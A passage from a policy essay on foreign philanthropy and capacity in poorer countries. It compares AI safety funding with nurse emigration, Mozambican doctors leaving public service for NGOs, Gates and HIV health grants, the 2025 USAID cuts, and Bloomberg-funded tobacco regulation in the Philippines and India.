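| Training rises by half and 40% leave | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Colleges have only 110 places and 30% leave | 110 | 33 | 77 |

If the number of trainees rises by a fraction *g*, the country gains as long as the share who leave is below *g*/(1 + *g*). That limit is one third when training rises by half, and about 9% when it rises by 10%.

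The example also assumes that the extra trainees are as likely to qualify as the first 100. At the Philippine pass rates, 58 of the first 100 would qualify, along with 19 of the extra 50. If 30% of those 77 people left, 54 would remain, four fewer than the 58 there would be if nobody could leave. The Philippines still gained because new nurses far outnumbered those who emigrated.

Unlike nursing degrees, AI safety fellowships do not automatically add places when demand rises. AI Safety South Africa had ten places for more than 1,000 applicants. Any gain from a programme like this would have to come mainly from people who learn new skills to apply, fail to get in, and use those skills at home. Nobody seems to track these people, although they may matter more to their countries than the few who get places.

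Universities can expand more easily. Two Condor Camp participants started a class at a Brazilian university on how AI models work internally, and it could admit more students if demand rose. The Philippine evidence suggests that adding courses at existing institutions is a practical way to expand.

The people who stay also need jobs that use their skills. India had companies that could hire programmers, but many countries have few or no AI safety jobs. General skills would help, since someone who can test a model for dangerous abilities can probably also test a bank's chatbot.

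Most of the research covers large middle-income countries, so Batista and colleagues warn that results may differ in poorer and more fragile ones. Khanna (2025), in *From Asia, With Skills*, attributes Asia's gains to a rapid expansion of higher education, strong science and engineering schools, good English and networks of emigrants. A small, poor country may lack several of these.

### Doctors who left the state but not the country

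In Mozambique, most doctors who left public service stayed in the country, so a count of emigrants would have missed them. *Brain Drain and Health Workforce Distortions in Mozambique* (Sherr, Mussa and colleagues, 2012) traced 723 Mozambicans who qualified as doctors between 1980 and 2006, using graduation lists, employment records and interviews with classmates. By July 2010, 181 of them, about a quarter, worked outside the public sector. Of these, 68 had emigrated and 113 were still in Mozambique, where 75 worked for non-governmental organisations (NGOs), 24 for aid donors and 14 for private employers. About 41 of the 113 had held senior management posts in the public sector.

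Moves to NGOs were also becoming more common. Of 574 doctors in public service in May 2008, 36 had gone to NGOs and seven had gone abroad by July 2010. Only three of the 135 who had already left the public sector came back.

Foreign funding for specific health programmes, much of it channelled through NGOs, grew from $75 million in 2003 to about $300 million in 2008. The study cannot show how many doctors would have left without this money, because it followed careers without a comparison group. Some might have emigrated instead, which would have been a greater loss to patients.

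Pay was probably an important reason trained health workers left Mozambique's government health service. Pfeiffer (2003), in *International NGOs and primary health care in Mozambique*, reports that NGOs in one province paid them $500 to $1,500 a month, while mid-level government staff earned $50. The government could not use foreign aid to raise salaries because its agreement with the International Monetary Fund limited spending. Doctors' official pay fell from $350 a month in 1991 to $100 in 1996.

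Pfeiffer did his fieldwork in the 1990s while running a programme for an American health agency in the province, and government staff often approached him for jobs. This gave him a close view of how NGOs recruited, but his account covers one province during a period of severe cuts. Public-sector pay was low outside Mozambique too. In Burundi in 2009, NGOs with money from a large international health fund paid two to three times as much as the public sector, according to *Analysis of human resources for health strategies and policies in 5 countries*.

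Donors also took up the time of people who stayed in their posts. NGOs paid government staff a daily allowance for field visits and training. Between 1992 and 1998 the usual allowance for a night away rose from about $3 to nearly $15, so staff could earn more from a week of travel than from a month's salary. When an NGO stopped paying, vaccination teams often refused to travel. AI donors could have a similar effect on a small ministry if its specialists spent much of their time at paid workshops.

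Doctors who joined NGOs still helped Mozambicans, and some of their projects supported the public health system. Sherr and colleagues argue that the system still suffered because junior staff replaced the experienced managers who left. Their concern is compatible with the more hopeful research on emigration, because where skilled people work within a country can matter as much as how many of them leave it. An analysis of 53 African countries, which Batista and colleagues cite, found no evidence that the emigration of doctors and nurses substantially reduced their numbers at home or worsened infant mortality. But when Nigeria's government randomly assigned new doctors to rural communities, infant deaths there fell sharply.

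No published study appears to count the officials who have left African, Asian or Latin American ministries for foreign-funded AI organisations. These organisations could pay much more than ministries, since many compete with foreign fellowships and technology companies for staff. But the pay gap may be smaller than in Mozambique, where government pay had fallen exceptionally low.

### A ministry with three AI specialists

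A country can gain AI specialists while the ministry that regulates AI loses them. A ministry might have only three: a lawyer who drafts rules, an engineer who tests systems, and a manager who knows which officials can approve an inspection. If the engineer leaves, testing stops until the ministry replaces her, even if many engineers work for companies in the same city. Specialists elsewhere in the country would help only if the ministry had a vacancy, permission to fill it, and a salary that one of them would accept.

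Small teams are also more fragile than large ones. Suppose each specialist in a team of three has a one-in-five chance of leaving in any year, regardless of what the others do. There is about a 49% chance that at least one leaves and about a 10% chance that two or more do. A team of 30 with the same turnover would lose about six people in an average year, but would almost never lose two-thirds of its staff. It could also have several people who understood each task, so recruits would have someone to learn from.

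One departure may make another more likely. The two people who remain have to cover their former colleague's work, and that colleague can tell them about better-paid jobs elsewhere.

Further training may also increase the risk that experts leave. Among more established doctors in Mozambique, those with a postgraduate qualification in public health were 3.6 times as likely to work outside the public sector as those with a clinical specialty. Some may have earned it because they already planned to leave, but NGOs and donors also wanted managers with this training. Similarly, a donor who sends one of the three AI specialists on a foreign fellowship may make her more useful to the ministry but also more attractive to other employers.

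Foreign-funded organisations that recruit from a small ministry could reduce the harm by waiting until the ministry has found a replacement, or by letting the specialist spend a day a week training her successor. Either would probably cost much less than training another specialist from scratch.

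## Global health: where foundation grants went and what they changed

The health donors whose NGOs hired Mozambique's doctors resemble today's AI safety funders in several ways. A few rich-country governments and foundations supplied most of the money, and much of it went first to large organisations near the donors, which then ran projects in poorer countries. Researchers have studied this arrangement for about twenty years, so the evidence is much better than for AI.

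The largest private donor, the Gates Foundation, is based in Seattle. In 2007 it paid out $1.22 billion for global health, equal to about three-quarters of the World Health Organization's (WHO) annual budget. One of its biggest grantees, the health non-profit PATH, is also in Seattle. With the foundation's help, PATH's yearly spending rose from under $20 million to over $150 million in a decade.

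Health and AI safety donors have different aims, however. Health donors set out to help people in poorer countries, so a donor who funds malaria work mainly through organizations in Seattle needs a stronger justification than a safety donor who funds technical research in Berkeley.

### Two counts of Gates Foundation grants

In *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009) collected every global health grant they could find on the foundation's websites for 1998 to 2007. They found 1,094 grants worth $8.95 billion and recorded where each primary recipient, the organisation named on the grant, was based. International bodies such as WHO and the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, received 40% of the money. Of the rest, 82% went to organisations in the United States, 13% to organisations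 in other high-income countries, and 5% to organisations in low- and middle-income countries. Only 12 of the 231 university grants went to universities in low- and middle-income countries.

In the sample of ten large AI grants from 2025, 86% of the money went to American organisations and the rest to British ones. McCoy and colleagues, judging from outside, also suspected that the Gates Foundation chose grantees largely through personal networks instead of independent peer review. AI safety funders similarly rely on trust and recommendations.

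The count's main weakness is that it ignores sub-recipients, the organisations to which a grantee passes on money. In a reply, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, researchers with large Gates grants for malaria work called this a serious flaw. They had an interest in defending their funder, but they were right that the method undercounts the money reaching poorer countries, because much of the Global Fund's money goes on to governments and groups there. McCoy and colleagues had already acknowledged this.

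Grants for work in one region can go to organisations in another. *Social sciences research in neglected tropical diseases 3*, a smaller study, covers 67 Gates projects from 1998 to 2008. Africa accounted for 55% of the projects and Asia for 28%, but 76% of the grantees were in the United States, 13% in Switzerland and 10% in Britain. African researchers and patients may well have benefited from these projects even so.

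Breen and Kumar (2023), in *Private foundations and their global health grant-making patterns*, made a similar count for 2018 to 2020. The next table compares the two counts. The American and other high-income shares for the later period are calculated from their figures.

| | 1998–2007 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 1,094 | 2,804 |
| Average awarded per year | $0.9 billion | $2.6 billion |
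| Share to international organisations | 40% | 32% |
| Share of the rest to the United States | 82% | 59% |
| Share of the rest to other high-income countries | 13% | 23% |
| Share of the rest to low- and middle-income countries | 5% | 19% |

The two studies define health grants slightly differently, so small changes mean little, but the rise from 5% to 19% is probably real. Direct grants to low- and middle-income countries rose from about $24 million to about $330 million a year. The yearly total for American grantees also more than doubled over the same period. AI safety funders' budgets are now growing too, so they can likewise spread their money more widely without taking any from older grantees.

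Much of the new money went to a few recipients. The Nigerian government received $75 million for primary health care, and two vaccine makers, one in India and one in Indonesia, received $116 million between them. Together these grants account for almost a fifth of the total for low- and middle-income countries. The distribution of university funding changed much less, with about 91% of the foundation's university money still going to high-income countries in 2018–2020. Other research funders gave low- and middle-income countries an even smaller share. According to *Tracking global resources and capacity for health research*, institutions in these countries received only about 1.3% of the $37 billion in grants that ten of the largest funders made in 2020. Some of those funders presumably exist to support research at home, so the comparison makes the Gates Foundation look slightly better than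 it should.

### HIV money and other health needs

These counts show who received the money, but not whether it changed what health systems worked on. HIV is a good test case because funding for it grew so quickly. In a 2008 paper, Jeremy Shiffman, then at Syracuse University, studied whether that growth came at the expense of other health needs. HIV's share of donors' health commitments rose from about 5% in 1992–93 to about 30% in 2003–05, according to a summary of the paper by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank.

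HIV's growing share of health aid did not leave less money for other health work overall. Total health aid quadrupled over the same period, from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion after inflation, and aid for everything except HIV rose from about $2.6 billion to about $7.8 billion. Shiffman found that funding for other infectious diseases and general health services increased, though far more slowly than funding for HIV, and that family planning was the only one of his categories to receive less.

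These trends cannot show what donors would have done without HIV. Donors might have given some of the money to malaria or family planning, or they might have given much less overall. In an earlier editorial, *HIV/AIDS and the rest of the global health agenda*, Shiffman welcomed the attention to HIV partly because it might have strengthened commitment to other health problems. If it did, HIV campaigners also helped raise money for other diseases.

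American aid followed a similar pattern. *‘Show me the money’*, an analysis of US health aid from 1995 to 2019, concludes that the HIV money probably added to other aid rather than replacing it, because total aid rose along with it. The shares for reproductive health and for strengthening health systems fell, but a falling share of a growing budget can still be more money, so this is only weak evidence that HIV funding displaced them.

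The effect was easier to see inside individual countries. In 2003 and 2004, HIV funding for Uganda and Ethiopia exceeded their governments' entire health budgets. Rwanda received $47 million for HIV and $18 million for malaria, although malaria was its leading cause of illness and death. In a report, the Rwandan government complained of "a gross misallocation of resources" and blamed the donors. *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations* draws on interviews with officials and donors in several countries, many of whom thought HIV programmes had too much money compared with the rest of health care. The interviews don't show how many patients suffered from the imbalance, but the people interviewed had to plan around it.

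Comparisons with disease burden also suggest that donors were not simply following need. McCoy and colleagues cite a study of four large funders, including the World Bank and the US government, which found that in 2005 they spent $1,029 per death from HIV and $3.21 per death from non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease. A gap of about 320 to one is hard to justify on medical grounds alone, but deaths are a crude measure of need, because HIV spreads, often kills young adults, and requires treatment for life. A foundation may also reasonably choose a disease because others neglect it.

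The US government estimated that its HIV programme, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), was supporting treatment for more than 2 million people in September 2008, up from 155,000 four years earlier. Few of them could have paid for the drugs themselves. Malaria research had also been badly neglected. It received about $84 million a year worldwide in the late 1990s, and the Gates Foundation helped to roughly triple that.

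Extra money can still displace other work if it draws on the same staff, as it did when NGOs paid Mozambican government staff to travel. *Exploring perceived effects from loss of PEPFAR support for outreach*, a study of Kenya and Uganda, notes that donor-funded outreach can take health workers away from their regular duties. There is strong evidence that donors changed the balance of health work, but only weak evidence that other diseases lost money, apart from the decline in family planning. Competition for staff was probably more common than loss of funding.

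### What stopped when American aid stopped

The dismantling of USAID in 2025 tested the effects of depending on a single donor. Health aid to poorer countries had already fallen from its pandemic peak of $80.3 billion in 2021, and it dropped to $38.4 billion in 2025, the lowest level since 2009, according to estimates reported by Euronews (2025). The estimates come from a University of Washington institute that began with a $105 million Gates grant. Health donors often fund the measurement of their own field, as AI4D does with its index.

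USAID had run much of PEPFAR's daily work, including clinics, supply chains and community programmes. allAfrica's *Pressure Points* reports that the American government ended about 65% of USAID's PEPFAR awards or left their future uncertain. A waiver allowed the supply of HIV drugs to continue, but patients also needed the organisations that delivered them. Patients in Uganda and Tanzania were skipping or rationing doses by September 2025, and some health workers there were working without pay, according to Think Global Health.

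Most accounts of the cuts describe cancelled contracts and interrupted services. Nobody seems to have published a full list of the clinics and NGOs that closed for good, so it is unclear how many of the losses are permanent. A health ministry that loses a foreign programme still has its own staff, buildings and legal powers, but an NGO that ran the programme under an American contract may have no money left to pay its staff.

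The cuts may also have weakened disease surveillance. Semafor's *Ghana's president offers insights on life after USAID* cites experts who thought the withdrawal of aid workers from the Democratic Republic of Congo had removed early-warning systems, so a strain of Ebola may have spread unnoticed for weeks in 2026. This would be hard to prove, since nobody knows when the old system would have detected the outbreak.

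Aid cuts could cause up to 22.6 million additional deaths by 2030, according to a study of 93 countries reported in Semafor's *Aid cuts could lead to ‘catastrophic consequences’ in Africa, study warns* (2026). Projections like this depend on how deep the cuts become and how much of the lost aid governments replace.

### Which governments replaced the money

Most of the governments heavily exposed to the American aid cuts did not replace the money in their next budgets. The Center for Global Development's *Aid Cuts Are Not Leading to Reforms in Sub-Saharan Africa*, from February 2026, examines 18 African countries where American aid had been worth at least 0.5% of national income. Twelve of the governments mentioned the cuts or a wider decline in aid. Only Tanzania and Sierra Leone proposed to raise more revenue in response, and no government moved money from lower-priority spending to health.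 Tanzania taxed alcohol, imported cars, telecoms, gambling, and rail and air tickets, while Sierra Leone did not specify its measures. Governments may have moved money later in the year without announcing it, and they may do more in later budgets.

*How African Governments Responded to the 2025 Aid Shock*, by Biniam Bedasso, an economist at the same think tank, the Center for Global Development, covers a wider range of responses. Bedasso collected 442 actions, plans and statements by African governments from 2024 and 2025. He scored each one for how directly it concerned the cuts and how much it committed the government to do, then subtracted each country's 2024 score from its 2025 score. The most aid-dependent countries generally responded least. The method favours governments that publish more online, and the comparison with 2024 only partly corrects for this. Still, the budget study used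 different evidence and also found little response in the exposed countries.

South Africa had the highest score. Its national and provincial governments quickly found money for HIV services and planned how to take them over. Bedasso points out that foreign aid to South Africa was concentrated in specific programmes, which the government could add to its own budget fairly easily. Where donors pay for parts of nearly everything, officials have to replace funding for many things at once.

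Ghana also had money to draw on. President John Mahama said that USAID had provided an average of $154 million a year, nearly half of it for critical health services, and that he had released $300 million from a government health fund. That is roughly four times the annual health aid Ghana had lost, though the figures are Mahama's own and it is unclear how much of the money has reached clinics.

Nigeria's results were mixed. Its government puts 1% of a central revenue fund into primary health care and has tried to bring donors' projects under one national plan. In the northern state of Sokoto, the aid cuts left clinics short of malaria nets and medicines. But the share of clinics without family planning supplies fell from 43% to 22% in six months as the state reorganised primary care, according to an interview in *Nigeria and Mozambique Show How Health Systems Can Withstand Funding Cuts*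 (Chironda, 2026). The interviewee directs the Nigerian work of Acasus, a consultancy, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing. If the numbers are right, services that the state ran itself improved while those that depended on USAID got worse.

None of these three countries was on the think tank's list of those most exposed to American cuts. They had less to replace relative to the size of their economies, and more ways to replace it. By contrast, Malawi and South Sudan depend on foreign money for as much as 60% of their health spending and face cuts of more than 40%, according to Zawya's *Spending cuts by G7 test the viability of cooperation*. Good planning could reduce the harm from a loss that large, but it probably couldn't replace all the money.

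Governments also had plenty of warning. In 2001, African leaders promised to spend at least 15% of their budgets on health. AP's *Ebola and hantavirus have Africa talking ‘health sovereignty’ as donor support fades* (2026) reports that only Rwanda, Botswana and Cape Verde are on track. A health-financing expert told AP that the subject had seemed theoretical as long as donors kept paying. This supports the view that aid can weaken a government's reasons to build its own capacity, though poverty and debt are also good explanations for the shortfall.

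American health aid continues on new terms. According to GZERO Media's *Where the US is cutting deals in Africa*, 26 countries had signed health agreements worth nearly $20 billion and would pay about 37% of that themselves. Nigeria would receive about $2 billion over five years if it raised its own health spending by $3 billion. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimates that by 2030 American health funding for 18 countries would be 59% lower than before 2025, as reported in *By 2030, US To Cut Health Funding To 18 Countries By 59%* (Cullinan, 2026).

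Some of the conditions go well beyond health. The United States asked governments to share citizens' health data, and in Zambia it linked the talks to access to minerals. Ghana, Zambia and Zimbabwe rejected the agreements. Ghana had already found other money, but Zambia and Zimbabwe were among the more exposed countries, so refusing probably hurt them more. With these conditions, the United States used its power more directly than any donor in the HIV studies, where donors mostly changed priorities by paying for what they cared about.

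### What carries over to AI governance

The Gates Foundation's grants became less geographically concentrated while its budget was growing, and AI safety funders could try to spread their grants in the same way as their own budgets grow. They could also publish the sub-grants that their large grantees make, which are missed when grants are counted by where the grantee is headquartered.

The HIV studies suggest that researchers checking for displacement in AI should measure how much money and staff time each topic receives, because shares alone can mislead. For example, a foreign grant for research on catastrophic risk could lower the share of Kenyan AI research devoted to surveillance without reducing the funding for surveillance research.

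Replacing lost AI grants should be much cheaper than replacing health aid. Ghana's yearly loss of USAID funding was 2,000 times the $77,000 that Open Philanthropy gave to AI Safety Argentina. Almost any government could afford a few grants of that size. But many countries have no AI regulator that could take over a testing team, whereas South Africa's health departments could take over HIV services because they already employed nurses and ran clinics. A donor who wants a testing team to last would need to settle early which public body will employ it and when that body will start paying.

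People can also count the results of health programmes, such as how many patients are on treatment or how many clinics lack medicines. AI governance has few equivalent measures. If a regulator prevents a hospital from buying a dangerous system, nobody can count the patients who would have been harmed. Donors may therefore rely on numbers that are easy to collect, such as how many graduates or policy papers a programme produces, and a finance minister may struggle to see what a funding cut would harm.

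In Bedasso's tracker, health accounted for well over two-thirds of the responses that directly addressed the aid cuts, while education barely appeared, perhaps because the harm from losing a teacher takes years to show. A country that loses its AI auditors would probably also be slow to notice the harm, and the first sign might be an incident that the auditors would have caught, as with the Ebola warnings in Congo.

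## Tobacco control: foreign philanthropy that paid for regulators

Tobacco control resembles AI governance more closely than HIV treatment does, because it depends mainly on laws and on officials who can enforce them. Its main private donor is the American businessman Michael Bloomberg. In the Philippines, his money helped the drug regulator hire staff to prepare rules on e-cigarettes. Members of Congress attacked the regulator for taking the money, and Congress soon afterwards passed a law that transferred the regulator's authority over e-cigarettes to another department.

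### The Bloomberg Initiative and the WHO treaty

Between 2005 and 2023, Bloomberg Philanthropies committed more than $1.58 billion to tobacco control, including $420 million for the following four years. Philanthropists may give more than that to AI safety in 2026 alone. But most large AI safety grants go to American and British organisations, whereas Bloomberg's programme is meant for low- and middle-income countries.

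The Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use still works through partners in rich countries. They include the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids in Washington, the health organisation Vital Strategies in New York, the International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease (The Union) in Paris, and universities in Baltimore and Chicago. Vital Strategies' *Where We Work in Tobacco Control* lists ten priority countries: China, India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Bangladesh, the Philippines, Mexico, Ukraine, Brazil and Türkiye. More than 50 countries have current grants. Grants are typically small. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Bloomberg Initiative Marks Milestone in Global Fight Against Tobacco* (2013) counted 500 grants worth $100 million in the first six years, or about $200,000 each.

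The money pays for the Union to help governments pass and carry out laws, and for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids to support local campaigners and governments. It also pays for advertising against smoking. In 2015 Bloomberg and the Gates Foundation started a fund that helps poorer countries defend against trade cases brought by tobacco companies, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Truth Squad*. Without such help, a small health ministry might drop a law because it could not afford the lawyers.

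Donors and governments share a standard for this work, the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC). The treaty came into force in 2005 and has 183 parties, according to *Advancing progress on tobacco control in low-income and middle-income countries*. Some of its duties are precise, such as requiring health warnings that cover at least 30% of the main surfaces of a cigarette pack within three years of joining. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests.

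In 2008 WHO summarised the treaty's main measures as MPOWER: monitor tobacco use, protect people from smoke, offer help to quit, warn about the dangers, enforce advertising bans and raise taxes. A health minister who accepts foreign help with one of these measures can tell critics that the country has already promised to adopt it. The treaty also calls for its parties to mobilise both private and public money for developing countries.

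The treaty seems to have mattered in its own right. *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control* drew on interviews with people involved in tobacco policy in 12 countries. Interviewees in Kenya, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Iran and Madagascar said their countries had no national tobacco law before joining the treaty, mainly because of industry interference. Kenya passed one three years after joining. Its 2010 constitution made treaties part of national law, which gave the government a stronger legal basis for detailed rules in 2014. The interviewees may overstate the treaty's importance because they work on tobacco policy, but its legal effect in Kenya does not depend on their opinions.

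The shared standard also lets the donor steer local groups openly. Applicants in the open round of the Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use's *Tobacco Control Grants Program* should address a gap in national policy on smoke-free places, warnings, advertising bans or taxes, or on protecting those measures from industry interference. Help with quitting is not on the list, so a Zambian group that wanted to run a clinic for smokers would need other funding or a different proposal.

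A critic quoted in Filter's *Will New Bloomberg Funds Spread Vape Bans in Low-Income Countries?* expects some groups to change their priorities to qualify for such large sums. Filter, a magazine that supports harm reduction, has a stake in the dispute over vaping, but the grant rules make the concern reasonable. It is easier to show that funders set the agenda here than at the ILINA Program in Nairobi, whose topics might have changed for other reasons. The funders' influence is also easier to defend here, because governments chose these policies when they joined the treaty.

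### Evidence on laws and smoking

*Global Lessons for Health Tax Advocacy* (2025), by Bloomberg's partners the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and GHAI, credits the campaign's support with contributing to more than 100 tobacco tax victories, in places as different as Senegal, China and the United States. The count doesn't show how many of the taxes would have passed anyway. *Adopting a WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control-Based Tobacco Control Law* (Crosbie, Edison and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of one case, Ethiopia, and credits both local and international advocates. It draws on public documents and nine interviews, but five of its eight authors worked for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

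The most detailed cross-country evaluation is of a British programme with similar methods. Siddiqi, Elsey and colleagues (2023), in *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control 2030*, studied this £15 million programme, which gave 15 low- and middle-income countries money, advice and training. In 2020 they surveyed the official responsible for the treaty in 14 of those countries. They scored the help each country received and the progress it made, then calculated the correlation between the two scores, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means none.

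| Area of policy | Technical help and progress | Money and progress |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-free places | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Packaging and health warnings | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Advertising bans | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| International cooperation | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Taxation | 0.61 | −0.18 |
| Governance | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Technical help looks much more useful than money, but part of that difference comes from the programme's design. Almost no country received money for tax work, for instance, so the survey could hardly detect whether money helped there. The scoring also inflates the results for technical help, because training counted as help and could also raise a country's progress score. The same officials reported both the help and the progress, and they had reasons to please the programme that supported them.

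Governance received the most help and had the highest average progress score, but countries that received more help with it did not clearly progress further than others. Only four of the 14 countries had a fully working committee to coordinate tobacco policy across government. Interviewees blamed industry interference, frequent changes of minister and a lack of political will, which training courses cannot easily fix. Georgia received more help with taxation than Zambia, but its progress score was about half of Zambia's.

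The study had no comparison group, and funders may prefer countries where officials are already prepared to act. Those countries would then make more progress even if the help had no effect. *Democracy, gender equality, advanced civil rights, economic welfare* links success in tobacco control to democracy and wealth, which might attract donors as well as make laws easier to pass. *Implementation of effective cigarette health warning labels* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2014) takes more account of such rival explanations by testing the treaty, state capacity, earlier policies and industry activity together as possible influences on warning labels in low- and middle-income countries. It does not isolate the effect of grants.

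Bloomberg seems to have chosen its priority countries more for their large number of smokers than for how easy reform would be. Tobacco laws in these countries still vary widely, despite support from the same donor. Türkiye became the first country to carry out all six MPOWER measures, in 2013. Indonesia has still not joined the treaty, and 62.7% of its men smoke, according to *Impact of district-level comprehensive tobacco control on smoking among adolescent boys*.

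According to Bloomberg Philanthropies, the average smoking rate fell from 22.8% in 2007 to 16.4% in 2023, but rising incomes, education and changing habits could account for some of the decline. Studies of the treaty's effect on smoking have produced conflicting results, and at least one found no significant change in the rate at which global cigarette consumption was already falling.

The evidence that the policies worked is stronger than the evidence that the grants did. *Global smoking-related deaths averted due to MPOWER policies* uses a model to estimate that 6.6 of every 100 smokers worldwide quit because countries adopted the strictest versions of these measures between 2007 and 2020. The figure was 7.8 in middle-income countries and 4.4 in low-income ones. The model does not cover who persuaded the countries to adopt the measures. No low-income country had adopted the highest standard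 of help with quitting, perhaps because clinics and telephone advice need staff every year, while a warning label costs a government very little.

GiveWell's *Tobacco control in low- and middle-income countries*, a brief review by an American charity evaluator, lists the impact of the Gates and Bloomberg funding as an open question. Tobacco-control donors probably helped some laws pass, but nobody seems to have estimated how much their funding has reduced smoking.

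### A grant to the Philippine drug regulator

In 2016 the Philippine Food and Drug Administration wanted to develop rules for e-cigarettes but had little money for research. It asked WHO, the Asian Development Bank and The Union for help. That December, Vital Strategies agreed to grant the agency up to $150,430 of Bloomberg's money, which The Union later managed. The government planned to add $335,864, so the grant would cover about 31% of the project. These details come from an unsigned draft of the Philippine House Committee on Good Government and Public Accountability's *Committee Report* (2021).

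*Emasculating the FDA* (Valderama, 2022) reports that the FDA spent about 3.5 million pesos, almost half the grant, on temporary staff who studied other countries' rules and the ingredients of e-cigarettes. The agency also bought laboratory chemicals and a computer system, and returned 1.6 million pesos. Permanent officials wrote the final draft of the rules, and the health department reviewed it. The foreign donor therefore paid for much of the research behind the rules, but not for the people who approved them.

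The grant became controversial in October 2020, when Representative Estrellita Suansing asked at an online consultation on the rules whether the FDA had received foreign money. An official at first denied it, and the agency then admitted it, according to Manila Bulletin's *House calls for tighter measures against foreign interference in local policy making* (2021). *House suspends public consultations on vape, heated tobacco* reports that Suansing and a colleague then called for the consultations to stop. The committee held two hearings, in March and June 2021.

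Several lawmakers argued that the grant violated national sovereignty. Jericho Nograles called it an "attack on our independence". Sharon Garin argued that a regulator could not easily oppose the views of an organisation that paid it. Rodante Marcoleta said he would have felt differently about a neutral donor. The Union campaigns against tobacco, so it is not neutral, and the temporary staff depended on its grant for their jobs.

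The Philippine civil service commission's representative told the committee that the grant was legal and would have been illegal only if the donor had interfered directly in making policy. FDA officials replied that they already opposed smoking, that the treaty guided their policies, and that The Union sold nothing they regulated. The health department, which oversees the FDA, had classified e-cigarettes as pharmaceutical products in 2014, before this grant. Nograles pointed out that the department had received $192,000 from Bloomberg around that time, but an FDA official said no such money had paid for the 2014 order.

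The content of the rules is better evidence about the donor's influence. One of the lawmakers behind the inquiry complained that the FDA's foreign funders wanted to ban e-cigarettes in poorer countries. Local anti-tobacco groups also wanted a ban. The FDA chose regulation instead, so the grant did not produce the policy the funders apparently preferred. It may still have made the rules stricter. Marcoleta thought the required studies would cost companies so much that the rules would be close to a ban.

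The committee accepted that the law allowed the FDA to take grants, but it questioned whether the agency should have taken money from a campaigning organisation and criticised it for not disclosing the grant. It said officials might be administratively liable, and recommended an audit and a ban on foreign private grants to regulators unless they are registered and disclosed. It also proposed a review of the FDA's research budget, since that budget might have made the grant unnecessary.

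The committee was more relaxed about the tobacco industry's money. It considered a 2010 circular restricting officials' contact with the industry legally void and wanted it reviewed quickly. It also thought the government should be able to accept the industry's donations under certain restrictions. If the committee had been concerned about conflicts of interest in general, it would have been at least as concerned about money from companies that the government regulates.

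### The tobacco industry's interest in the inquiry

While the committee was investigating the FDA, the House was considering a bill to move regulation of e-cigarettes from the FDA to the Department of Trade and Industry. The bill would also lower the minimum age for buyers from 21 to 18 and allow more flavours and online advertising. Valderama reports that some of the lawmakers who questioned the FDA had been on sponsored trips to tobacco companies' facilities in Europe. Deogracias Victor Savellano, who co-wrote the resolution that started the inquiry, represents a tobacco-growing province and said he was protecting its farmers.

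Philip Morris's charitable giving in the Philippines rose from $2.9 million in 2019 to $13.4 million in 2020, according to Ulysses Dorotheo, who runs a regional anti-tobacco group (Villaruel, 2021). Much of the increase was for masks and other pandemic supplies. A foundation that distributed the company's money helped places or organisations linked to five of the FDA's critics in Congress. This does not show that the donations changed anyone's position, since politicians from tobacco provinces already had reasons to support the industry.

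Bloomberg's network paid for both investigations. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids supported Villaruel's article, and The Union supported Valderama's on behalf of STOP, a tobacco industry watchdog. Bloomberg had given $20 million to start STOP, according to Medical Xpress (2018). The journalists disclosed the support, and Valderama asked Philip Morris's Philippine affiliate for comment, but it declined. Readers who already distrusted the FDA's foreign grant would probably distrust this reporting too.

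The House passed the bill on 25 May 2021, before the committee's second hearing, so the committee's findings cannot have caused that vote. They may have helped the bill in the Senate, which passed its own version in December. The FDA and the health and education departments asked the president to veto it, according to Asia News Network's *Bill allowing younger Filipino vapers lapses into law*. He neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became law on 25 July 2022 (*Bill giving DTI power to regulate vapes, e-cigarettes lapses into law*, 2022). The older, stricter law had taken full effect only that May, according to VERA Files' *Health advocates warn of vaping epidemic*.

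The FDA's director general, Rolando Enrique Domingo, had resigned in January 2022. The grant was at most one of several reasons. Valderama connects his departure with the questioning over the grant, but that inquiry had ended months earlier, and *House panel backpedals after pushing raps vs DOH, FDA chiefs* reports that the same committee had also recommended charges against him over COVID-19 drugs.

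In April 2022, before the bill became law, Valderama wrote that it would make the grant worthless. That slightly overstates the loss, because some FDA staff presumably kept what they had learned and could advise the trade department. But the agency lost its main power to use that knowledge. A legislature can take away a regulator's authority in a single vote, even if donors have helped it hire researchers.

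### India's limits on foreign-funded advocates

India's government restricted foreign-funded tobacco-control groups by cancelling their licences instead of holding a public inquiry. Indian organisations need a licence under the Foreign Contribution Regulation Act to receive foreign money. In October 2016 the government cancelled the licences of health groups in Bengaluru and Assam, according to Scroll.in. In April 2017 it cancelled the licence of the Public Health Foundation of India, which had received 1.83 billion rupees from the Gates Foundation. The Hindu reports that the home ministry accused the foundation of using foreign money to lobby members of parliament, the media and the government on tobacco.

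The foundation denied lobbying (Governance Now, *PHFI denies lobbying with parliamentarians on tobacco control policy*, 2017). The ministry also accused it of financial violations, including undeclared bank accounts, so tobacco was not the only stated reason. The case of four other groups that had received Bloomberg money is clearer, because a senior home ministry official confirmed that the ministry had refused to renew their licences because of anti-tobacco lobbying (*For 'lobbying' violating FCRA norms*, 2017).

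Two years earlier, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had called Bloomberg a "friend" and announced a joint programme on city development. The government evidently objected to the work he funded rather than to him. In a 2016 note that Reuters later reviewed, home ministry officials wrote that Bloomberg's charity had successfully lobbied for larger warnings on cigarette packs, and worried that it was running a campaign to "target" Indian tobacco businesses. If the officials were right about the warnings, the campaigners' success made them more vulnerable. Business Standard's *Delhi govt bars Bloomberg-funded charity body from tobacco control work* describes the note and a further restriction in Delhi in 2018.

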